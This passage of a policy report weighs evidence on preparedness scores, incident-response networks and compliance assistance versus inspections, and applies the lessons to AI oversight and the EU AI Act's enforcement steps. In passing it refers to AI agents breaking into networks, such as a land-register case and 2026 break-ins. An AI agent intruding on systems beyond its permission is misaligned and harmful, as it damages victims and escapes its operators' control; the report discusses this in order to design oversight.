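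By the last period, scores on 25 of 28 matched items no longer differed significantly. Only 22 evaluations took place in that period, though, and a small sample can hide real differences. Governments may have become more honest, but the WHO also rewrote the two questionnaires to match more closely. All the researchers work for the WHO, which designed both assessments. Agreement between the two assessments does not show that either measures readiness.

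### What the scores predicted in COVID-19

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per head in the pandemic up to July 2020 with two measures of preparedness: the JEE, and the Global Health Security index, which private organisations compile for almost every country. Both correlations were weak and, contrary to expectation, higher-scoring countries recorded slightly more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found the same pattern early on in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union (a correlation of 0.52), but by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55).

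*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, tried to remove the obvious distortions. It used estimates of all infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, including those that officials had missed. It adjusted infection rates for factors such as income, altitude and population density, and death rates among the infected for age, smoking and other risks. None of the 12 measures of preparedness it tested had a meaningful association with either outcome, but countries where people trusted one another more had fewer infections. If this link is causal, raising such trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40 per cent of infections. That is far from certain, since trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

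The main objection is that well-prepared countries test more people and so record more of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that by the end of 2021 rich countries had recorded 28 per cent of their infections and sub-Saharan Africa less than 0.5 per cent. When the study used estimated infections instead of recorded cases and adjusted for income, a 10 per cent higher index score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections in the first 100 days and 9.1 per cent fewer after 300. Deaths, adjusted for age as well as income, followed a similar pattern, though the result was borderline by 300 days.

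This is a good answer to studies of reported cases, but not to Bollyky and colleagues, who also used the same institute's estimates of infections. The disagreement probably comes from their other adjustments and the longer period they covered. The estimates come from models, and some of Ledesma and colleagues' results depend on which model they use. For example, the index was associated with more complete death records when they used the institute's figures for excess deaths, but not when they used the WHO's or *The Economist*'s. One of the researchers also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to run the index.

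Wealth may explain much of the apparent benefit. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted deaths above the normal level in 59 countries. Across the whole group, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they separated advanced from emerging economies, the association mostly faded. A country's score may therefore tell us mainly that it is rich and well governed. (Splitting 59 countries in two also makes a real effect harder to detect.)

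*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 91 countries, those with higher JEE scores had fewer deaths from ordinary infections before the pandemic, but not fewer from COVID-19. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* reports the same pattern in 96 countries. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is because the JEE checks that a testing system exists, whereas in a pandemic the system must also expand very quickly. In April 2020, for example, the United States had carried out nearly four million tests and Nigeria about 7,000.

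These studies evaluate the scores and do not compare countries that received help with similar countries that did not, so they cannot show that capacity building failed. They still give donors good reason not to accept a higher score as proof that their funding was effective.

### Money and the 2025 amendments

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. It awarded about $885 million to projects in 75 countries in its first two rounds. Donor and recipient governments have equal numbers of seats on its board, much as they do in the ozone fund. The Pandemic Fund is too new to have a useful record. But because countries asked for far more than it could give, researchers could later compare those it funded with similar ones it turned down, which would give better evidence than another correlation with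 an index.

Amendments to the health regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They add prevention to the core capacities, create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority that coordinates the work at home. The United States and the EU wanted a stronger check on compliance, but the amendments created a committee in which states discuss their difficulties and learn from one another. Developing countries wanted a new fund but got a mechanism for coordinating existing money. Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil, although seven of the eleven said they only needed their parliaments' approval first. A separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in 2025, cannot open for signature until members agree on an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them.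 According to the WHO, members arranged further talks for July 2026.

The regulations still depend on cooperation, and governments cooperate more readily with routine requests than urgent ones. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that 191 of 197 states submitted their self-assessments for 2025. When the WHO asked governments to verify possible outbreaks that year, they answered only 61 per cent of its 255 requests within 24 hours. The WHO's emergency workforce had also shrunk by 23 per cent. Ramakrishnan writes for an advocacy network that wants more help for developing countries, but these figures all come from the WHO's own reports.

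Reporting can also harm the reporting country even when the rules impose no fine. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly announced the coronavirus variant later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

### Nuclear accidents

On 28 April 1986 workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive contamination that had drifted from Chernobyl. The reactor had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet Union had not told its neighbours. By September, governments had agreed on two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

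The notification convention requires a state to warn the IAEA and any country at risk, without delay, when an accident may send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. The assistance convention settles in advance how help will work, because terms are hard to negotiate during an accident. A state describes what it needs, and any party it asks must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory and normally has to protect the foreign team from lawsuits there.

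The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre handles warnings and requests around the clock. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) suggests that a similar centre could keep communication channels ready for an AI emergency and help ensure that developers have plans for one. The IAEA centre also keeps a register on which about forty countries have listed teams and laboratories that can, for example, find lost radioactive material, estimate radiation doses and treat patients. The centre can use the register to see whom to call, but each government still decides whether to send anyone.

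Exercises test these arrangements. The simplest check only whether each country's official contact answers, while the largest simulate a severe accident from start to finish and take place every three to five years. Romania hosted one of these full simulations in June 2025, involving more than 75 countries. A government can also invite foreign specialists to review its emergency plans.

Governments have asked for help only occasionally, and the best-known cases involved abandoned radiation sources rather than power stations. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scavengers opened a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. Four people died, and foreign specialists helped to treat the injured. In Georgia in 2001, three men gathering firewood found two hot metal objects, which were powerful radiation sources from Soviet generators, and slept beside them for warmth. After Georgia asked the IAEA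 for help, Georgian crews rehearsed with foreign advisers and recovered the sources by working in very short turns, and hospitals in France and Russia treated the men. Both countries lacked specialised skills that others could supply, which is the situation the assistance-first view describes.

Japan had money, engineers and decades of experience when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. It also had an emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant, but the building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and staff had to abandon it within days. In its later report, the IAEA criticised a widespread belief in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were too safe for an accident on this scale.

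In 2007, an IAEA review of Japan's nuclear regulation recommended clarifying how two of the responsible bodies divided their work. Japan replaced both with a new, more independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Earlier reform might not have prevented the accident, but the delay shows that a capable government can easily put off advice from a reviewer it invited. Outsiders also depended heavily on Japan for information during the accident, and the IAEA had no clear mandate to forecast how it might develop until the agency's members assigned that role in September 2011.

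### National cyber teams

In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a student, Robert Morris, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department then paid Carnegie Mellon University to create the first computer emergency response team, a group that receives reports of attacks, warns others and helps victims to recover. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, counted 139 countries with a national team of this kind.

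The ITU helps countries set up their first cyber incident-response team. Its advisers first look at the country's laws, existing staff and likely users. They then help to design the team, install its software, train its members and run drills with neighbouring countries. Established teams also train new ones, as Japan's has done in Asia, the Pacific and Africa. A team that wants to join FIRST, the main international association of such teams, needs existing members to sponsor it.

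That trust proved useful in Estonia in 2007, when floods of hostile traffic overwhelmed government and bank websites. Estonia's national team, then a year old, needed network operators abroad to block the sources, but operators do not cut off traffic at a stranger's request. Several well-connected internet engineers happened to be in Tallinn for a conference, and they vouched for the head of the team. A country with standing contacts would not have to rely on such a coincidence.

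Many teams measure their maturity with a model called SIM3, which covers about 45 aspects of their organisation, staff, tools and procedures. Each gets a level:

- 0: the team has not considered it;
- 1: members know what to do but have not written it down;
- 2: they have written it down;
- 3: the head of the team has formally approved it;
- 4: somebody above the head of the team checks it regularly.

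Teams can assess themselves or have an outside assessor do it. The levels are clear and fairly easy to verify, but like JEE scores, they don't measure how well a team responds in practice, so a team could reach level 4 on everything and still take three days to answer a call.

Having a national response team does not guarantee that a country can cope with a major cyberattack. Costa Rica created its team in 2012, but in 2022 criminals hacked its finance ministry and other agencies, and the tax and customs systems were down for weeks. The president declared a national emergency. Foreign governments and companies helped with the recovery, and in 2023 the United States promised $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences. The money might have done more good before the attack, but funding is usually easier to raise after a crisis.

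### Free scans and warnings

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides the best figures on voluntary help. It offers any eligible organisation free scans of its internet-facing computers and regularly sends those that sign up a list of weaknesses. By August 2024 nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure had enrolled. CISA says organisations typically reduce their exposure by 40 per cent in their first year. However, it does not compare them with similar organisations that stayed out, and those that volunteer are probably more concerned about security to begin with.

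CISA also warns organisations that have not enrolled. In 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings about devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to exploit. The recipients fixed, protected or disconnected the device in 852 cases (49 per cent). CISA sent more than 1,200 other warnings that year to organisations where intruders seemed to have got in but had not yet locked any files.

Some recipients would have acted anyway, and a 2014 experiment gives a better idea of how many. Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, emailed one group of network operators that still had a serious software flaw and delayed telling another. After about a week, 39.5 per cent of the first group had begun to fix it, against 26.8 per cent of the second. The free email made a substantial difference, but most recipients had still done nothing.

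CISA publishes a list of security flaws that attackers are using and sets deadlines by which federal civilian agencies must fix them. Other organisations can follow the list voluntarily. Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, found in 2024 that the agencies met the deadlines more often than other organisations did. This suggests that requiring fixes achieves more than publishing the list alone, although better staffing at the agencies may also explain some or all of the difference.

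Free services depend on continued funding. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the organisations it helped had no say in that.

### What an AI programme could copy

Each field has ways to find weaknesses before an emergency, and most would transfer to AI at modest cost.

| Practice | Existing example | AI version |
|---|---|---|
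| Unannounced contact checks | The IAEA's simplest exercises | Call regulators and developers at night, and publish how long they take to answer |
| Outside review | JEE visits, IAEA reviews | Watch officials secure an AI agent's logs in a staged incident |
| A register of teams | The IAEA's list | List people who can read agents' logs or rerun an incident |
| Terms agreed in advance | The assistance convention | Settle secrecy, liability and costs before anyone travels |
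| Sponsored membership | FIRST | Let established evaluators vouch for new ones |
| Free scanning | CISA | Search for exposed or badly configured agents and tell whoever runs them |

The contact check should come first because it is the cheapest and the hardest to fake. The WHO's figure of 61 per cent is more informative than many of its capacity scores because it measures what governments did when asked to respond. An AI programme could report the same measure for each participating country and developer.

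Most small countries should probably add AI specialists to their national cyber team instead of creating a separate AI team. The cyber team already has a duty officer, foreign contacts and regular incidents to practise on, as Nigeria's polio centre did. In the land-register case, it may also have powers that the AI regulator lacks. It would still need help with incidents that involve no intrusion, such as a benefits system that wrongly rejects thousands of people.

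The nuclear register would be harder to adapt to AI. A government that asks for help after a nuclear accident usually controls the site, so the foreign team can start work on arrival. In the land-register case the foreign company holds the records, so a visiting expert might never find out why the agent broke in. An AI register should therefore include developers as well as governments, and each should promise in advance to preserve its logs and provide someone who can stop an agent.

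Exercises also need some surprises. Countries that scored well on familiar diseases had no clear advantage against a new one, and AI models change faster than most viruses. Officials who know that a drill will involve a stolen password will prepare for that. The organisers could choose a recent failure that the participants have not seen, withhold its cause, and make the developer's usual contact unavailable for the first six hours.

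## How firms are helped to comply in workplace safety, pollution control and nuclear power

The effects of help and penalties are easier to compare among firms than among states. One law may cover thousands of firms, some of which see an adviser and others an inspector, and public agencies count the injuries and violations that follow.

### Free visits from safety consultants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sends inspectors whose findings can lead to fines. It also funds consultants, mainly employed by state agencies and universities, who visit small and medium-sized firms on request. These visits are free and confidential, and the consultants cannot issue fines. In the 2010 financial year, they made over 30,000 visits to workplaces with more than 1.5 million workers, according to Safety News Alert's *10-year study*.

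Federal rules set out what happens:

1. The employer asks for a visit and decides how much of the workplace it will cover.
2. The consultant walks round the site, talks to workers and explains what is wrong.
3. They agree on a date for correcting each serious hazard. If workers are in immediate danger, the employer has to protect them at once.
4. The employer posts the list of hazards where workers can read it.
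5. If the employer misses a date and gets no extension, the consultation manager must tell OSHA's enforcement staff.

Apart from such referrals, inspectors may not use the consultant's file to build a case. OSHA also postpones routine inspections while a visit is under way, but it still responds to deaths, complaints and immediate danger.

Washington State runs its own version of both services. *Injury Claims after Inspection* (2018), from its Department of Labor and Industries, gives the same basic rule. Employers must correct any faults a consultant finds, but those faults bring no citation (a formal finding of a violation, often with a fine).

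### What happened to injuries in Washington

The department also runs the state's insurance fund for injured workers, so its researchers can match each visit to the claims that followed. In *Workplace health and safety regulations*, Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003) used these records to compare inspections with consultations. At fixed workplaces such as factories and shops, claims fell more at inspected firms than at firms with no visit, but firms that had a consultation showed no such advantage.

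A later analysis found better results for consultations, after which claims became less frequent and less costly. Foley and three colleagues (2012) matched ten years of visits to claims from stable firms with a single location and at least ten full-time employees. The department summarises their results in *OSHA Enforcement Activity Reduces Claims Incidence Rate* (2014). Inspections were associated with a 4 per cent fall in claims for lost working time, relative to uninspected firms. Where the inspector issued a citation, claims for injuries other than strains and similar disorders fell by 20 per cent relative to uninspected firms.

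The annual reports since then vary considerably. Safety+Health's *Inspections, consultations continue to drive down workers’ comp rates in Washington state* reports that, in one year, claims rates at fixed workplaces fell by 30 per cent after a consultation and by 3.1 per cent without a visit. At small fixed workplaces that had a consultation, they fell by 58.2 per cent. That last figure needs caution because, as Foley (2022) explains in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2019-2020*, few consultations qualify for the analysis and in some years they show no significant effect. The inspection results are steadier, and the department's *DOSH Inspection Effectiveness* (2019) reports that inspected fixed workplaces consistently cut their claims by 10 to 15 per cent more than comparable uninspected ones.

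Researchers at the department that carries out the visits wrote *Effectiveness of compliance activities*, and they report that their method can evaluate only about 15 per cent of those visits. For example, it excludes a chain with forty shops because the chain's claims can't be matched to the one shop that was visited.

### Why volunteers make a poor comparison

Employers who ask for a consultant, like the organisations that sign up for CISA's free scans, may already care more about safety. A new manager who requests a visit is probably also replacing old machines, which would have reduced injuries even without the visit.

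Other employers ask for help after a bad year. Suppose a factory averages ten injuries a year, has fourteen by bad luck, and calls in a consultant. Injuries return to ten the next year, a fall of 29 per cent, even if the consultant achieved nothing. Washington's researchers adjust for each firm's size and past claims, which removes part of the problem. But the department's *DOSH Inspection Effectiveness* (2025) shows that they compare the year of the visit with the year after it, so an accident that prompted the visit can inflate the starting figure.

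The bias can also make consultation look less effective than it is. If mostly careful employers volunteer, even a good consultant will have fewer injuries left to prevent. The claims records do not show which effect is larger.

Studies of ordinary inspections also face selection bias, because inspectors tend to go where somebody has been hurt or has complained. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard methods of matching inspected firms with others can produce "highly inaccurate results". The same bias affects the finding that inspections with citations work better than those without, because inspectors cite the firms with the worst faults, which have the most room to improve.

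### Inspections chosen at random

California's safety agency selects some workplaces for inspection at random, which solves most of this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or survival.

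This is the best evidence that inspections prevent injuries. It is less clear why they do, because an inspector who points out an unguarded saw gives the employer information as well as a reason to fear a fine. The researchers also did not send consultants to a third group of workplaces, so the experiment does not show whether inspectors or consultants prevent more injuries.

Reviews of the wider literature generally favour penalties. In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) selected 43 studies from 11,947 publications. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Foley was one of the reviewers, so the review is not fully independent of the Washington research.

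Several studies suggest that assistance and enforcement work well together. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* describes an American study in which inspections combined with consultations may have reduced deaths more than inspections alone did. In two others, firms adopted more safety measures when a session with managers followed the inspection. But firms that receive both visits also get more attention, and a second inspection might have helped as much as the session. In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues call for randomised trials of enforcement methods, which would help settle such questions.

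### Help for polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began formal "compliance assistance" after a reorganisation in 1994. Its regional offices visit firms, run workshops and publish guides. The programme's standing has depended on the president. In 2003, under President Bush, the agency's plan listed assistance as its first method of increasing compliance. President Obama's proposed budget for 2012 would have moved all the separate funding for assistance to monitoring and enforcement. Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, points out that neither change seems to have been based on any evaluation.

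Evidence from two states suggests that some polluters needed help to comply. Stafford cites a New Hampshire finding that fewer than half of the state's hazardous-waste producers met the training rules, largely because they thought the safety training required by OSHA would count. In Minnesota, researchers found that ignorance explained firms' failure to report toxic chemicals better than deliberate evasion did.

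Stafford tested whether help reduced violations among almost 350,000 producers of hazardous waste. She sorted them by size:

- large producers, with more than 1,000 kilograms a month;
- small producers, with 100 to 1,000 kilograms;
- the smallest, with less than 100 kilograms, which have the lightest duties.

The ten regional offices gave very different amounts of help. In 2006 the Midwest office made about 6 assistance visits per 100,000 facilities, while the office for the northern Rockies and Great Plains made 1,466, mostly to car-service centres. Stafford compared these rates with violations in 2007. An agency finds violations only where it inspects, and it tends to inspect the firms it suspects, so she used a statistical model that estimates the chance of inspection and the chance of violation together.

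More visits were associated with fewer violations overall and among small producers, although both results were significant only at the looser of the usual thresholds. Large producers showed no improvement, perhaps because they already understood the rules or needed help that the EPA was not offering. The number of firms reached in any way and the number of guides and workshops produced, which were the other measures of assistance, had no detectable effect.

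She also estimated the size of the effects for a typical facility, which had about an 8 per cent chance of violating the rules. Two more assistance visits per 1,000 facilities would lower that by 0.70 percentage points, and 18 more inspections per 1,000 would lower it by 1.46. The visit rate covers all facilities the EPA regulates across a region of several states, whereas the inspection rate covers only hazardous-waste facilities in one state. The same rate can therefore mean many more visits than inspections, so the figures do not show that a visit is about four times as productive as an inspection, as simple division would suggest.

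A greater weakness is that assistance varied only between regions. Stafford had hundreds of thousands of facilities but only ten levels of help, and she could not see whether the firms that received a visit were the ones that improved. Anything else that differed between the regions in 2006 could have affected the result. (It did survive when she removed the visits to car-service centres.)

Stafford tested whether help and penalties strengthen each other, which matters for the escalating approach. In states with higher average penalties, visits seemed to work better among the smallest producers but less well among large producers and in the full sample. She concludes that there is no consistent relationship, and the estimated effects were tiny.

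However, she found that the smallest producers were less likely to be inspected in states with their own assistance programmes. If those states were using advisers in place of inspectors, they provided more help but lost some of their ability to detect violations.

### Letters that inform and letters that warn

A recent experiment separates the effects of information from those of threats more clearly. American building contractors who disturb old lead paint need a certificate from the EPA. The online application is simple, but very few contractors have a certificate. The EPA's roughly 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year reach less than half a per cent of renovators. When the EPA wrote the rule, it expected to need sixteen people to enforce it nationwide.

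For *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency's California office to find out what would persuade contractors to apply. They randomly divided 25,000 uncertified contractors into five groups. In early 2023, one group received a letter that explained the rule, how to comply and where to get help. Three groups received the same letter with a short addition, and the fifth received nothing. The table shows how many in each group had a certificate four months later.

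| Letter | Never certified before | Certificate had expired | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Information | 2.2% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Information and a warning about inspections | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Information and an appeal to protect people's health | 1.9% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Information and news that a large retailer hires only certified contractors | 1.5% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

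The two-sentence warning told contractors that the agency gives priority to inspecting uncertified firms and that many of those inspected end up paying penalties. It raised the response by half among contractors who had never held a certificate. It made no significant difference among those whose certificates had expired, for whom a reminder seems to have been enough. The warning did not put this second group off, although Ayres and Braithwaite's account of resentful managers suggests it might have.

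Short and colleagues present this as evidence that deterrence works better than cooperation, which is fair for the three additions. But most of the gain came from the plain information letter, which raised the overall rate by 3.8 percentage points, while the warning added 0.8. Supporters of penalties can reply that the information letter also mentioned possible penalties and came from an agency that could impose them. The study did not test help from anyone without power over the recipients.

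The warning cost the agency almost nothing, so it is attractive to a small regulator, but its effect may fade once contractors notice that no inspector comes. The experiment measured applications for a certificate, not whether contractors handled lead paint more safely. About 95 per cent of the contractors who got the warning still had no certificate after four months, though some may not have needed one.

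### How the nuclear industry polices itself

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators had misunderstood what was happening, and the lessons of an earlier event at a similar plant in Ohio had never reached them. Later that year, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

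The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) both inspects nuclear plants and helps them improve. A team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks watching how people work, then grades the plant and tells its managers what to improve. INPO also sends advisers, accredits training and circulates lessons from near misses. It keeps its evaluations confidential so that staff can speak openly and managers can admit problems.

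Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why rival companies accepted oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After Three Mile Island, they believed that an accident at any one plant could close all the others, so each had a stake in how the worst-run plant operated. INPO had no legal power, but it used that fear to put pressure on the companies it helped. At an annual meeting, chief executives learned how every plant had scored, in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to them. Poor scores could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

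The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of this pressure without legal force. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the plant for years and pressed its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to improve it, but the company made promises and changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

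The shutdown gave INPO's advice a force it had lacked. INPO told the company that its senior managers were part of the problem, as well as its operators, and criticised a recovery plan that did little to change management. The company's chairman and president both left in 1988. The reactors restarted in 1989, after the regulator was satisfied with the changes.

The regulator and INPO each provided something the other could not easily supply. The regulator could close the plant, which embarrassment had not achieved. INPO had years of detailed knowledge about how the company was run, and its judgement carried weight with other nuclear executives, who could hardly dismiss it as an outsider's complaint. The case also counts against relying on confidential advice alone, since the plant kept running through years of warnings.

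American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than at the start of the 1980s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves part of the credit, but the regulator tightened its rules over the same period, and operators gained experience. No group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO and the regulator could also both miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither overseer had noticed the damage as it grew.

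AI developers resemble the nuclear companies in some ways. There are few of them at the frontier, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that one company's failure can bring the whole industry under suspicion. But most American electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies that did not compete for the same customers and could usually recover the cost of safety through their prices. A frontier developer that shares its test failures with rivals may help them overtake it. An AI version of INPO would need strong rules on what information its visitors may take back to their own companies, and a regulator with the power to order shutdowns.

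### Inspectors who punish, teach or do both

Brazil's labour inspectors all have the same legal powers but wide freedom in how they handle a case, and some rely on fines while others prefer to teach. Roberto Pires's *Promoting Sustainable Compliance* (2008) compares cases in which inspectors took different approaches to similar problems.

Firms that were only fined often paid or contested the fine and went on as before. Those given only advice tended to agree with the inspector but change little. The lasting improvements came where inspectors used fines to get the employer's attention, gave advice, and found a legal or technical solution that made compliance practical and affordable for the firm.

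This supports one claim in the case for escalating penalties, that help and penalties can strengthen each other. Pires also explains how, which the statistical studies mostly do not. But the evidence is limited, because he studied few cases and could not assign inspectors to firms at random. Inspectors who both helped and penalized firms may have been more skilled or persistent than the others, and they presumably spent more time on each firm. Two more visits from a strict inspector might have achieved some of the same improvement.

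### Which firms respond to help

Assistance works best with firms that are small or confused. Stafford found an effect from assistance among small waste producers but none among large ones, and contractors who had once held a certificate needed little more than a letter. For AI, this favours sending advisers to hospitals, small developers and public agencies such as the land registry. A frontier developer is more like a large waste producer, so a general guide to its duties is unlikely to change much. It may still benefit from outside experts, as OpenAI did when reviewers found weaknesses in its monitoring.

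Evidence on inspections and warnings is more reliable than evidence on help, because researchers have used random selection to test inspections and warnings. Nobody has yet shown that a well-designed programme of advisory visits does less good than spending the same money on inspectors, though readers can easily mistake better evidence for a larger effect.

A regulator could test whether advisory visits help firms comply without forcing any firm to accept one. It would choose at random which firms to offer a visit, then compare all the firms that got an offer, including those that turned it down, with all those that did not. This removes the bias that comes from looking only at volunteers.

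Suppose 5 per cent of firms would arrange such a visit anyway, and an offer raises this to 25 per cent. A year later, the firms with an offer have 2 per cent fewer incidents as a group. The offer changed what 20 per cent of firms did, so (if it affected only firms that then had a visit, and the firms started with similar incident rates) the effect per additional visit is

*2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 per cent*

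An AI regulator that receives more requests for help than its advisers can handle could choose firms by lottery and get this evidence at almost no cost. It would need several hundred firms to measure an effect on serious AI incidents, because these are rare. With fewer firms, it could measure a more common outcome, such as whether a firm can produce an AI agent's logs within an hour.

### Whether advisers should report to inspectors

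Keeping consultants and inspectors apart encourages employers to ask for visits, but a consultant may then know about a dangerous machine for weeks before an inspector who could act hears of it. The point at which consultants must tell inspectors is therefore critical.

The table gives plausible results under three rules for 1,000 hypothetical firms, each with one serious fault that inspectors are unlikely to find.

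| What advisers report | Firms that ask for a visit | Faults corrected | Known faults left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault, at once | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only faults that a firm fails to correct by the agreed date | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Nothing | 220 | 150 | 70 |

In this example the conditional rule, which is close to OSHA's, does best. It deters only 20 firms from taking part, and the threat of referral gets the remaining faults corrected. If it deterred more than 70, complete secrecy would correct more faults. None of the studies above measured how many employers stay away because of the referral rule, so nobody knows how close the real programme is to that threshold.

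Separating advice from enforcement can also keep inspectors from seeing a problem that many firms share. If thirty firms tell their advisers about the same faulty component, inspectors should hear about the component even if they never learn the firms' names. An advisory service can publish the number of firms reporting a problem without breaking a confidence, provided that enough firms are involved that none can be identified. OSHA's posting rule gives inspectors another way to learn about hazards, because workers who see the posted list can complain to an inspector themselves.

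Fully separating advice from enforcement is difficult for a small AI regulator. If it has three technical staff, the person who advises a company in March may be the only one able to investigate it in June. Borrowing advisers from another country or a university would leave the regulator's own staff free to enforce. The advisers would need written terms that each company accepts before the visit. The terms would set a deadline for fixing an ordinary fault, such as incomplete logs, and keep the fault confidential if the company met it. If an AI agent was already inside someone else's network, the company would get neither a deadline nor confidentiality, and the adviser would have to call the regulator and the victim that day.

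## AI laws that offer help and hold penalties in reserve

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps companies follow the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to punish companies that break those rules, so a developer that admits a fault when asking for advice is also admitting it to the enforcer. South Korea and some American states combine help and penalties differently. All these schemes are new, so their design is easier to judge than their results.

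### The EU's steps for model developers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to spend that year helping providers comply, particularly those that followed the Code of Practice. The code turns the Act's broad duties on transparency, copyright and safety into practical steps. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

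Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, so the Office still has to check, and it prefers to start by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The sequence is close to an enforcement pyramid:

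1. The Office discusses with the developer how it assesses and reduces risks.
2. It formally requests documents and information.
3. It evaluates the model, or appoints independent experts to do so, and the developer has to give them access.
4. It requires the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
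5. The Commission fines the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Only a fine above €400 million would deter the hypothetical developer from skipping its evaluation. If fines are capped at 3 per cent of turnover, a fine that large is possible only when the company's turnover exceeds about €13.3 billion. For a smaller developer, the power to take a model off the market is the stronger threat.

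The rules for the third step appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a copy of a Commission regulation that took effect on 10 August. The regulation gives the Commission powers unlike any that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers it runs on, including every level of access the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

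When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or any other provider, in at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert in writing. These precautions are sensible but may be hard to apply, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of those people have worked with the companies that make such models.

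In an emergency, the Commission can skip steps. If it sees preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent danger, it can order interim measures, such as stopping a release, before it opens formal proceedings. This partly answers the worry that persuasion may come too late for a model that nobody can recall, but the Commission can stop a release only if it hears about it beforehand.

A developer that receives preliminary findings normally has at least 21 days to respond. The Commission's published answers set no time limit on the dialogue before those findings. Under EU Pilot, the Commission's open-ended talks with governments became very slow.

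### The first formal requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them.

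According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

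The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring such a request or for giving a misleading answer. For the AI systems that the Office supervises, a company is free not to answer a simple request.

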